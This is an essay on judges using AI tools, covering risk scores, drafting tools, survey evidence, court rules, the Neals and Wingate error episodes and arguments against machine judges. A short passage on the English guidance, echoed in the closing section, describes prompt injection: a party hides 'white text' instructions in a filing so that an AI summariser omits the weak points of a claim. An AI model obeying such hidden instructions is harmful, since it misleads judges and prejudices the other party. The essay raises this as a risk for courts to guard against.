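# Whether judicial decisions can stay human when judges use AI tools

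## How AI tools enter a judge's work

Judges in many countries now work with software that sorts incoming cases, estimates whether a defendant will come back to court, finds precedents, condenses files and writes first drafts of rulings. Courts that allow such software generally add that the decision remains the judge's. Many judges and court officials think a judge can use the tools and stay in charge of the outcome. Others want to reserve judging for people, and some would let machines decide certain cases outright. Part of the disagreement is about principle, but much of it is about facts: whether the tools change rulings, how far the firms that build them can steer a result, and whether a losing party can find out and object.

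A decision aid is software that gives a judge a score, summary, recommendation or draft but leaves the decision to the judge. An automated decision takes effect without anyone having assessed the case. Almost everything in use today is a decision aid. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public register of court technology. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, most of them European, and notes that nobody has yet reported a fully automated decision process without human supervision. The register depends on what national contacts send in, so it may be incomplete.

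### One case, from filing to judgment

Suppose prosecutors charge a man with burglary in an American court. Probably no single court would use all of the following tools in his case, but each kind except the last is in use or being tested somewhere.

Software can act before any judge knows the case exists. In Spain, the court filing platform LexNET scans incoming documents, picks out names and other details, and fills in the routing form that a lawyer would otherwise complete by hand. Other systems allocate cases or rank them by priority. This work is mostly clerical, though ranking cases by urgency also affects how long people wait. Software can also filter evidence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for England and Wales, describes "technology assisted review", in which lawyers mark some documents as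 relevant by hand and a system learns from those choices to find others.

Soon after an arrest, a judge must decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The case file may contain a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend or miss court, shown as a number or a category. If a jury convicts the defendant, the judge may receive another score at sentencing. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission has issued a scoring tool for that purpose, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with judges there about how it affected their practice.

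Suppose the defence now asks the judge to exclude the stolen goods because the police searched the man's flat unlawfully. The judge needs to know the law on searches. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, the Washington Post reporter Daniel Wu describes how Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, is testing a research tool from the start-up Learned Hand. She asks it which authorities control a particular subject in California.

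Judges also use AI tools to find the facts in long case files. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu that he feeds the filings into an AI tool and gets back a timeline and a list of the parties' claims, work that would take a law clerk up to an hour. In an age discrimination suit, he would upload all of the evidence and ask for any statement that appears discriminatory. This asks more of the tool than a timeline does, because it requires a judgment about what "appears discriminatory", and if the tool misses a remark on page 900 of a deposition, the judge may never read it. English judges have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that he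 or she had used Copilot. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and left no evaluation to the tool.

Before the hearing Rodriguez might also ask for questions to put to a lawyer, or for the weak points in a plaintiff's argument.

Judges also use AI tools to draft and check rulings. Rodriguez, Jessner and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, all told Wu that they decide first, then have a tool write a draft, which they edit. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, writes the draft himself and has Copilot check it for internal inconsistencies. A Bulgarian system in CEPEJ's register generates draft judicial acts from binding case law and from rulings that senior judges have selected. The most extensive use may be in China. According to *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a language model in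 the Shenzhen courts covers 85 steps of the process in almost all civil and commercial cases.

The remaining possibility is an automated decision. For the burglary defendant, a high score would produce a detention order without a judge looking at it. Technically, this is only slightly different from having AI draft an order for a judge to sign. Germany's StruKI project applies AI to legal aid applications and to cost orders in mass proceedings. In such bulk work, the difference between a decision aid and an automated decision may depend only on how long someone spends checking the output.

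### How a risk score is computed

To build a risk score, analysts collect the records of thousands of past defendants and note a few facts about each one at the time of arrest, such as age, earlier convictions, missed court dates and other pending charges. They also note whether the person came back to court and whether the police arrested them again. A statistical procedure then finds the weights for these facts that best reproduce those outcomes.

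One common procedure, logistic regression, adds the weights into a sum $s$ and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

In a simplified example with made-up weights, every defendant starts at −2.0, an earlier missed court date adds 0.9, and another pending charge adds 0.5. A real tool would have more weights. A defendant with no missed date or other pending charge has $s = -2.0$ and a probability of about 12% of missing court. The burglary defendant has both, so $s = -0.6$ and his probability is about 35%. If the designers label everything above 30% "high", the judge sees the label "high" for him.

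The judge therefore reads "high risk" about a man even though roughly two-thirds of people with the same few recorded facts came back to court. The figure describes that group, and it reflects a new job or a sick mother only if the designers gave such facts a weight. The 30% cut-off is also somebody's choice rather than a result of the data. Where the old records use a new arrest as the outcome, the score predicts arrests rather than crimes.

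### How a language model produces an answer

Most research assistants, summarisers and drafting tools use a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. It builds the reply by repeatedly choosing a word or part of a word that is likely to follow everything before it. This basic procedure does not check whether a case exists, and an invented case name can be as likely as a real one. The model can therefore produce a hallucination, which is false content, such as a non-existent case, presented as fact.

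Legal research products try to prevent this with retrieval. When the judge types a question about the search of the flat, the product searches a fixed collection of judgments and statutes for the passages that match best. It passes those passages to the language model with the question, and the model writes an answer, usually with links. Court administrations also build such tools for themselves. Furnival Chambers' *The Use of Generative AI in the UK Criminal Justice Court System* (2026) describes a pilot that uses more than 300 documents to answer court staff's queries.

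The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user usually cannot see. The developer might instruct the model to rely only on the retrieved passages, stay under 300 words and avoid recommending an outcome. An instruction to begin with the arguments for admitting evidence would change the order of what the judge reads, even if the question and passages stayed the same.

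Retrieval makes invented cases rarer. It is less effective at preventing wrong accounts of real cases, and if the search misses the controlling precedent, the judge gets an answer that looks complete without it. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study that found mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries to the legal tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies replied that their products have improved a great deal since then. Whether or not that is true, a two-year-old figure is a poor guide to current products.

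### Automation bias, anchoring and override

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it oneself would have led to a different conclusion. A judge who agrees with a risk score after reading the file may not be biased, since the file may support the score.

Anchoring is the influence of a first number or draft on a later judgement, and it can affect even a judge who checks the AI tool's output. A judge who sees a suggested sentence of 24 months may think hard and settle on 20, when they would have chosen 14 without the suggestion. A prosecutor's demand can also anchor a judge, but the defence hears it and can respond.

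An override is a judge's decision to depart from a tool's recommendation. Although overrides are easy to count, they are hard to interpret, because a judge who almost never departs from the tool may be deferring to it, or it may recommend what she would have done anyway. To tell these apart, researchers have to estimate what she would have decided alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes how Angelova and colleagues studied overrides by using the random assignment of cases and training models to predict the judges' own decisions.

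Deciding a case before having an AI tool draft the decision keeps the draft from anchoring the outcome, but an AI-generated timeline or summary that the judge read before she had a view can still anchor it.

### How common the tools are

The most careful count covers federal judges in the United States. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, listed 1,738 active judges and drew about 29% at random from each of four groups: bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. That gave 502 people. The researchers, most of them at Northwestern University, emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 replied. (Rodriguez is a co-author, though only the Northwestern team saw the raw answers.)

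Of those 112, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Bob Ambrogi reports on LawNext, a legal technology news site, that 17% used one weekly and 5.4% daily. The university titled its announcement *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), which fairly describes the share who had ever used a tool but overstates regular use. The most widely used tool was the AI research function in Westlaw, a legal database, at 38.4%, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%.

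Legal research was the most common task (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents for the case file. Of the 110 judges who answered, five (4.5%) selected "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) selected "make decisions". The questionnaire defined neither phrase. Because 33 judges use AI for legal research but only five said it informs their decisions, most of the 33 presumably took "inform" to mean something stronger than finding the cases on which a ruling rests. The 4.5% is therefore a weak measure of AI's influence on decisions and probably understates it.

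Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way for their survey, which had a 22% response rate. That calculation treats the 112 respondents as a random sample. The 502 judges contacted were chosen at random, but they decided for themselves whether to reply, and 390 did not. If none of those 390 had ever used an AI tool, the share of users in the whole sample would be 14%; if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone is not enough to determine the true share. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, or users may have preferred to keep quiet, and the researchers say they cannot tell which.

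The uneven response rates between the groups matter less. Bankruptcy judges replied most often (33.7%) and appeals judges least (11.8%, only six people), but weighting each group to its actual size still puts weekly or daily use at about 22%. The survey supports the claim that a good number of federal judges had tried these tools by the end of 2025 and that regular users were a minority of those who answered. It does not support the claim that "six in ten federal judges use AI", though such figures tend to be repeated that way.

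Judges also had to answer for their staff's use of AI, but several wrote that they did not know what their clerks did. 39.8% reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, which was higher than the rate for judges themselves. About a quarter (24.1%) had no official policy on AI use in chambers. One judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo she had already written herself, and ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake.

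For *Judicial use of generative AI*, the National Center for State Courts held one-hour interviews in October and November 2025 with 13 state and federal judges in ten states. The judges were already known as early adopters, so the fact that all 13 used generative AI doesn't show how common it is among judges in general. The interviews do show how willing users work. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, several compared the software to a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. Several had stopped using it for legal research, the top use in the federal survey, because checking the output used up the time saved.

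Figures from elsewhere are less precise. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) reports that about half of judges and law clerks in American state courts use AI for legal research, but the whole survey had 116 respondents, including IT staff and administrators, and the institute's parent company sells such tools to courts. UNESCO (2024) reported that 44% of "judicial operators" used AI tools for work in 2023. That term includes prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges, as Tse (2024) points out in *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for AI use in Courts and Tribunals for Comments*, so the 44% is not an estimate for judges alone.

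In February 2026, the CEPEJ register of AI tools in judicial systems listed 70 systems under decision support and 43 under case sorting and workflow, according to the Greek Ministry of Justice's printout of the register, *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026). Some systems appear in more than one category. Of the 51 tools that CEPEJ added in 2025, 33 fall under decision support.

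### What "a human decision" can mean

The 13 early adopters agreed unanimously that judges must remain "the deciders". Nearly everyone in this field says something similar, and the phrase can carry at least three meanings:

1. *Signature.* A person signs the ruling and answers for it.
2. *Independent assessment.* A person assessed the case independently and could have decided otherwise.
3. *True reasons.* The published reasons are the ones that moved the judge.

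The judge at the burglary defendant's bail hearing has forty such cases that morning. Her screen shows the words "high risk" and a finished draft order refusing release. She reads the label, skims the order and signs it within a minute. She has not opened the file, which contains a letter from the man's employer. The drafting tool supplied the reasons cited in the order, which are the gravity of the charge and his weak ties to the area. She refuses release because of the risk score, which the order does not mention. She has signed the order without assessing the case independently, and the reasons it gives are not hers.

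A decision can also be human in one sense but not in another. A judge who follows an AI tool's score and says so openly gives true reasons without having assessed the case independently. A judge who decides from the file alone and then asks a language model to justify the result has made an independent assessment, but her ruling may include a ground that she never weighed and left in because it read well. That problem is older than language models, since law clerks have long drafted opinions, but a clerk can usually ask the judge why she reached the result.

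Anyone can check a signature, but the other two depend on what the judge was thinking, and so far the evidence about that consists largely of judges' own accounts. Courts rely on human oversight to make sure that judges have assessed what they sign. Human oversight here means a rule or practice under which a person reviews a tool's output and can reject it. Sargeant found that British policy and judicial guidance treat such oversight as the main safeguard, and that no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK had examined whether the oversight works.

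## The view that judges can use AI and stay in charge

Most courts that have set rules on AI let judges use it and hold the judge responsible for the result. Supporters point out that judges have rarely worked alone. Law clerks read the filings, look up the law and often write the first draft of an opinion. The parties' lawyers supply most of the arguments and precedents, and each side writes to win. A judge who works through a clerk's draft and signs it has decided the case, and supporters see no reason to treat a language model's draft differently.

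Supporters of this view also say that the judge's signature makes clear who answers for a mistake. A losing party who appeals a wrong ruling doesn't have to show whether the error came from a clerk, the other side's brief or software, because the judge is responsible for the whole ruling.

The other part of the argument is that courts are slow. Pakistani courts had 2,221,512 pending cases in 2024, according to Jamali's *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, a commentary on the Supreme Court judgment of the same name. The case concerned a Lahore landlord who wanted to evict his brother. According to the High Court of Sindh's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025), the brother stopped paying rent in July 2016, the landlord began proceedings in 2018, and three lower courts reached conflicting results. The Supreme Court sided with the landlord in 2025. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, who wrote the judgment,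 argued in it that overburdened courts should adopt AI, since the constitution promises justice that is both fair and fast.

The landlord's case is better evidence that courts are slow than that faster drafting would fix the delay. The Lahore High Court ruled in March 2022 and the Supreme Court heard the case in March 2025, so the landlord spent three years of the delay waiting for a hearing. Faster drafting shortens that kind of wait only if it frees judges to hear more cases.

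The comparison with clerks has limits too. A judge chooses her clerks, learns over months which of them is careless with dates, and can ask one why a precedent is missing from a memo. She can ask a language model the same question, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how the omission happened. Briefs have a different safeguard, because the opponent can reply. The parties can't reply to an AI summary they have never seen, though supporters can fairly say that the same has always been true of a clerk's private memo. But the judge knows much less about the model than about her clerks.

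### What the rules require

Shah's 18-page judgment is the most favourable to AI of the leading official texts. In the long extracts in 24News HD's *Artificial intelligence can't substitute judge's decision-making*, he approves of AI for legal research, drafting, comparing foreign law, organising and summarising files, and keeping rulings consistent. He also takes the strictest position, that a judge who delegates the core of judging to AI commits misconduct. Shah left the details to Pakistan's judicial policy committee, which issued its rules on 29 April 2026, according to Dawn's *NJPMC issues guidelines for AI use in judicial institutions* (2026).

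The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for England and Wales, dated 8 October 2025, is more reserved and more practical. American federal judges have had interim guidance since 31 July 2025. The courts declined to share it with the press, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), so the public knows it mainly from a letter that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent to Senator Charles Grassley. UNESCO has published guidelines for courts worldwide. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes their 15 principles and separate advice for court bodies and individual judges. Odisha Plus' *UNESCO Global AI Guidelines for Judicial Systems* (2025) reports the guidelines' practical advice.

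| | Tasks | Checking | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan (2025 judgment, 2026 guidelines) | Research, summaries, sample drafts, organising evidence; never the decision | The judge answers for accuracy and must record independent reasoning | The judge answers for it; courts must secure the data of parties and witnesses |
| England and Wales (2025) | Summaries, emails, memos, presentations; advice against legal research and legal analysis | Check everything before relying on it; always read the underlying documents | Enter nothing in a public chatbot that is not already public; report leaks |
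| US federal courts (2025, interim) | Courts should consider defining tasks locally; caution against delegating decisions, extreme caution on novel legal questions | Review and independently verify all output | Recommendations on protecting court data |
| UNESCO (2025) | Warning against general-purpose commercial models for legal analysis | Verify every output | No confidential data in public chatbots |

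The widest disagreement is about legal research. Shah lists it first among the useful applications of AI. English judges are told that AI tools are a poor way to find new information they cannot verify, though they may use one to remind themselves of a case they would recognise. Part of the disagreement arises because the advice covers different products. The English warning is mostly about public chatbots, whose answers about the law rely heavily on American and historic material. Shah's list includes Westlaw and LexisNexis, as well as Judge-GPT, an assistant built for Pakistani law that about 1,500 district judges use. But it also includes ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which are public chatbots, and on those the disagreement remains. American federal judges report using AI for research more than for anything else, although English judges are advised to avoid that use.

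All of the guidance requires judges to do the checking themselves. The guidance for England and Wales is the most explicit about how: "Judges must always read the underlying documents." It also lists summarising long texts as a useful task for AI, but under this demanding rule a summary can only help a judge find her way around the documents. If it saves her much more time than that, she has probably left some of them unread.

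The English guidance also warns that a party can hide instructions in a filing as "white text", such as white letters on a white page, which software can read but a person can't see. A party might use this to make a summariser leave out the weak points of a claim. A judge who reads the filing won't see the hidden instruction, but she will see the weak points and may wonder why the summary omits them.

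Confidentiality is the most settled of the three subjects. English judges must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. In practice, such rules push judges towards tools their court has licensed.

The rules also differ in force. Pakistan's Supreme Court refers to misconduct, while the Administrative Office calls its text temporary guideposts made up of suggestions. Pakistan's *National Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Institutions of Pakistan* are also unusual in requiring judges to record their independent reasoning. Most of the rules ensure only one of the three meanings of a human decision, the judge's signature. Pakistan's guidelines and the English duty to read the documents also aim for independent assessment.

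### Deciding first and drafting afterwards

The Texas judge Xavier Rodriguez has given the fullest public account of how a judge might use AI and stay in charge in practice. In *Judging AI* (2025), he traces his interest in AI to *La Union Del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a trial he held without a jury, in which advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged two dozen provisions of a Texas election law. He reports that the trial record included about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript.

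A judge who sits without a jury must write findings of fact and conclusions of law, which set out what happened and how the law applies to it. Rodriguez and his staff wrote 130 pages of them in the traditional way. He gave public court documents to an AI tool and had it draft findings for comparison only after he had released the order. Denning notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that the AI draft covered one of the legal claims in the case. Rodriguez also compared the tool's summary of testimony with one by his intern. The tool produced its summary in seconds, with citations to the record. The intern took far longer but wrote a more focused summary.

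Rodriguez told Bloomberg Government that with such tools the parties could have had their answer in two months instead of the ten it took. The two months is his untested estimate, based on a partial draft in a case he already knew thoroughly. A judge who had not just spent ten months on the record would need longer to spot wrong findings. At two minutes a page, reading 5,000 pages of transcript takes about 170 hours, or a little over four working weeks, and Rodriguez had also sat through the trial. Two months would therefore leave time to read everything, and the saving could come from the writing.

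Rodriguez's experiment with AI came too late to affect the ruling, but he still drew suspicion. Judge Edith Jones, who sits on the federal appeals court above his, raised his AI use in a footnote to an opinion, but conceded that "whether it was this case is uncertain", as JetStream Security quotes her. eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026) defends him on the ground that the AI draft came after the human work.

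Rodriguez told Wu that he now has AI draft rulings in areas of law he knows particularly well, after he has decided the outcome. His knowledge makes him more likely to notice when a draft misstates the law. His staff must clear any new AI tool with him and check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis.

If a judge decides before AI drafts the ruling, the draft can't influence the outcome, but anything she read earlier still can. Suppose a judge who works in this order hears the burglary defendant's motion to exclude the stolen goods. She first reads an AI summary of the file, which says "officers entered with the flatmate's consent". She concludes that the search was lawful, and then has the tool draft the ruling. The summary omitted a moment deep in the transcript of the police video, when the defendant stood at the door and told the officers to leave. Under the US Supreme Court's 2006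 decision in *Georgia v. Randolph*, a flatmate's consent does not justify a search for evidence against a resident who is present and refuses. The judge made her decision before the tool drafted the ruling, but she based it on the incomplete summary.

Other early uses carry a weaker form of the same risk. A list of suggested questions directs the hearing towards some issues and away from others. If a judge asks a tool for the weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument but not the defendant's, she gets one side's case without anyone intending it. She can reduce these risks by reading the main documents before the summary, or by using the summary only to find relevant pages in the documents.

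Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write" because reasons that seemed sufficient in the courtroom prove inadequate when written down, and they change the result. A language model can usually produce fluent reasons for whichever outcome the judge gives it. A judge who decides a case and then has a model write the opinion therefore loses some chances to discover that she was wrong, unless she tests the reasoning as thoroughly when editing as she would have when writing.

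### The Neals and Wingate orders

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued orders containing AI errors. Their letters to the head of the Administrative Office, which Senator Grassley made public, show unusually clearly how human oversight fails.

New Jersey judge Julien Neals was handling a securities suit against the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix. Neals (2025) explains that a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research on the opinion without telling anyone. Both the law school and Neals's chambers prohibited using it, though the chambers' rule was unwritten. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including cite-checking, in which staff confirm that each quoted case exists and supports the point. An early draft went onto the public docket on 30 June without any of this review.

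The opinion stood for three weeks. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers sent the court a list of errors, which Grassley (2025) sets out. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made, including a claim to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It quoted words from judgments that did not contain them. It also stated that courts had refused to dismiss earlier suits when they had dismissed them. That last kind of error favoured the plaintiffs, because Neals was deciding whether to dismiss their suit. He withdrew the opinion on 23 July and issued a new one on 19 August, in which he refused to dismiss the case.

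Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals answered by quoting the new opinion's footnote 13, which acknowledges that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft but does not mention AI.

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order on 20 July that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) writes that a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Here too, an early draft went out without the usual review. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the resulting errors: parties not in the case, misquoted state law, factual claims the record did not support, and four people who do not appear in the case.

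The state's lawyers asked for a correction. On 23 July, the day Neals withdrew his opinion, Wingate replaced the order and took the original off the public docket. In August he called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them. In an October letter he attributed them to "a lapse in human oversight" and wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error in the core legal reasoning. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the order, which misquoted the statute it suspended.

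The two judges responded differently. Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting, and strengthened his review process. Wingate announced no ban in his letter, but a second clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff attach a printout of every cited case to the final version.

Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who trains other judges on AI, told Bloomberg Government that the best approach is to embrace the technology. A ban is also hard to define. Neals exempts ordinary research tools because their AI functions are now unavoidable, and both judges disclose that their cite-checking software contains AI, so their clerks must check its results.

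Supporters of AI in chambers can read the episode as a failure to follow the rules, and they are probably right, since an ordinary cite check should have caught the invented quotations. But neither judge states in his letter that he had read the draft before it went out, and in both cases the defendants' lawyers found the errors, not the court. Those lawyers were capable, and the errors were easy to prove. A person without a lawyer might have missed them. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, says in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that a lawyer's mistake leads to a sanction, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law".

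### The case against relying on human oversight

Some critics think the problem is more basic than two skipped reviews. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and often cannot tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies do harm. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty tool by pointing to the person who reviews it, and when something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the vendor or the officials who chose the tool.

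Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, add that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. A person might be there to correct errors, to give the affected party the dignity of a human decision, or to take the blame, and a setup that suits one purpose may defeat another. The three also argue that adding a person to a machine can combine the weaknesses of both rather than the strengths, as when a rushed person uses a tool whose output sounds certain. On this view, a rule that judges are "personally responsible" ensures that somebody answers for the ruling but doesn't make the judge better able to find mistakes.

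The 2025 orders fit much of this account. Neals blamed "human error", Wingate blamed a lapse in oversight, and each dealt with the staff member involved. A Perplexity spokesperson told FedScoop (*Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*) that users should check the tool's work, and that it was 1.84% inaccurate by the company's own daily measure. The company did not specify 1.84% of what. If it meant individual statements, and errors were independent, an order with 100 such statements would contain at least one error about 84% of the time. A reviewer would then have errors to find in most orders, even though the tool was nearly always right. Neals's ban fits the account less well, because he responded to the failure of oversight by rejecting the tool.

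Green's evidence also comes mainly from scores and recommendations, where a reviewer often can't tell that a particular prediction is wrong. Legal text is easier to check, which is the supporters' best reply. If a draft quotes a judgment, a clerk can open the judgment and look for the words. That takes a minute or two and hardly depends on the clerk's intuition about the software. Wingate's new rule makes this check a routine that others can inspect, because they can see when a printout is missing.

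Training can also help if it steers judges towards tasks whose results they can check, and Pakistan's national guidelines require training for judges and staff. Time for checking is harder to provide, because the judge with forty bail cases in a three-hour morning has four and a half minutes for each, however well trained she is. Time used to reduce a backlog is not available for reviewing the AI's output, and a court that uses AI mainly to get through more cases will tend to put the backlog first.

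Checking citations has limits too. A clerk who checks every authority in a draft will find those that are false or misquoted, but not a controlling precedent that the tool left out, because the draft doesn't cite it. The same is true if the tool leaves out the defendant at the door in the police video. To catch an omission, someone has to do the work the tool was supposed to save, by searching the law or reading the record without starting from the tool's output.

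Green proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt a tool. Courts could gather some of this evidence with few resources. They could plant known errors, including a few omissions, in practice drafts, give judges and clerks their usual amount of time to review the drafts, and count how many of the errors they catch. Neither the English guidance nor Pakistan's national guidelines requires such a test.

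## The view that judging must be reserved to people

Green's doubts about human oversight rest on evidence, so a good enough test could resolve them. Other critics hold that a person should decide a case even where a machine would make fewer mistakes. Some of their arguments apply only to automated decisions, while others also apply to a judge who relies too heavily on a decision aid.

### A judge who could be the defendant

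The American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, grant that machines may one day outperform human judges. Their case against machine judges runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy people govern themselves, so those who judge should be the equals of those they judge.
2. Two people are equals in this sense only if their roles could be reversed, so that the judge could one day face the same process and suffer the same penalty.
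3. A machine can't go to prison or lose custody of a child.
4. A machine therefore shouldn't judge people, however accurate it is.

Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone of burglary is bound by the same law and could later be tried under it. They think this gives judgment a sense of "there but for the grace of God". They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

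The second premise does not make clear how likely role-reversal must be. If it must be a real likelihood, many sitting judges fail the test, since a federal judge with a salary for life is very unlikely to face a burglary charge. If a bare legal possibility is enough, every judge passes, but then it is unclear why that possibility would make a judge more careful. The better reading is probably the legal one, on which the judge is bound by the law she applies, whatever she feels about it.

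Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversal is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. If one such end is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept for themselves, role-reversal may be a necessary safeguard only for human judges, because a machine has no comfort of its own to protect.

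Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that equality between judge and defendant matters in itself. Their later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), calls this a "deontic" reason, meaning a duty that holds regardless of results. But the paper also defends role-reversal because it makes mercy easier, which is a result, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi can then ask whether there is another way to get that result. The argument is strongest for someone who already believes that being judged by an equal matters.

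Equality can also be a reason to automate decisions. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from theories on which people are free and equal when nobody dominates them. An official with discretion has power over the person in front of her, so they conclude that automating the decision can make people freer, though they acknowledge another reading of these theories. Their argument works only if automation removes that power. If the power moves to the people who write the software, the defendant is still subject to it and can no longer see who holds it.

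### Reasons that someone holds

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, the law professor Pasquale (2018) is concerned more with what a judge must be able to do than with who the judge is. A losing party needs to know why he lost to decide whether to appeal. Pasquale wants explanations "from persons, for persons", and a person who takes responsibility for each decision. Otherwise, he argues, officials can use the software to avoid responsibility, and some errors will never be discovered.

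This leaves open why a machine couldn't supply the explanation. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also opposes AI judges, though not on the ground of role-reversal. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he argues that a valid ruling has to rest on a rationale, and that even a system that predicted perfectly how a good judge would rule would be relying on correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. In the burglary case, a system might correctly predict that a judge would exclude the stolen goods, but it wouldn't be excluding them because the defendant stood at his door and refused the search.

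The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas makes a more cautious version of the argument in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He complains that people ask whether AI rulings would match the law but neglect the process that produces them. He argues that the rule of law also requires that someone can explain a decision and answer for it, and that the court and the citizen have obligations to each other. Tasioulas considers losing these things a drawback, but one that might be acceptable in some kinds of case, so he doesn't rule out replacing judges with machines.

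Human judges are an awkward standard for transparency, because the reasons they publish are not always their actual reasons. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, who think algorithms make the factors in a decision far more visible than people do. This is clearly true of a simple risk score, because anyone with the formula can remove a missed court date from the inputs and see the probability fall, while nobody can run the same test on a judge. It is less true of a language model, whose written reasons may not describe how it arrived at its answer.

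Defenders of human judges can reply that a judge who holds a reason is bound by it later. If she rules that a flatmate's consent fails when the resident objects, she is committed to the same rule next month, when it may suit her less and lawyers will quote it back to her. This reply explains why someone must stand behind the reasons, but it doesn't require the judge to have thought of them herself. She can meet the requirement by testing an AI draft and signing it only if she comes to believe its reasoning.

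A plan in Nevada would make that second kind of signature more likely, though it concerns unemployment benefits rather than court cases. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if he agreed. If he disagreed, he would revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The state hoped to cut the time spent on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Because five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript and only disagreement leads to an investigation, a referee would have a strong incentive to adopt the tool's reasons without examining them.

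### A hearing and the possibility of mercy

Courts promise parties a hearing, and some critics think only a person can give one. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who held that the affected party's right to present proofs and reasoned arguments sets adjudication apart. If a machine can't respond to reasons, a hearing before it is only a formality. They also cite the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that a hearing shows respect because it treats the party as someone with his own view of how the law applies to him.

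A supporter of AI judges could say that a party mainly needs his argument to be able to change the result. This is easy to test by removing the argument and seeing whether the output changes. But a change doesn't show that the party was heard, because hidden white text in a filing can also change the output. The system would have to respond to good arguments and ignore bad ones, a harder test that some human judges would also fail. Even a system that passed wouldn't satisfy Waldron's idea if respect can come only from someone who understands what he has been told.

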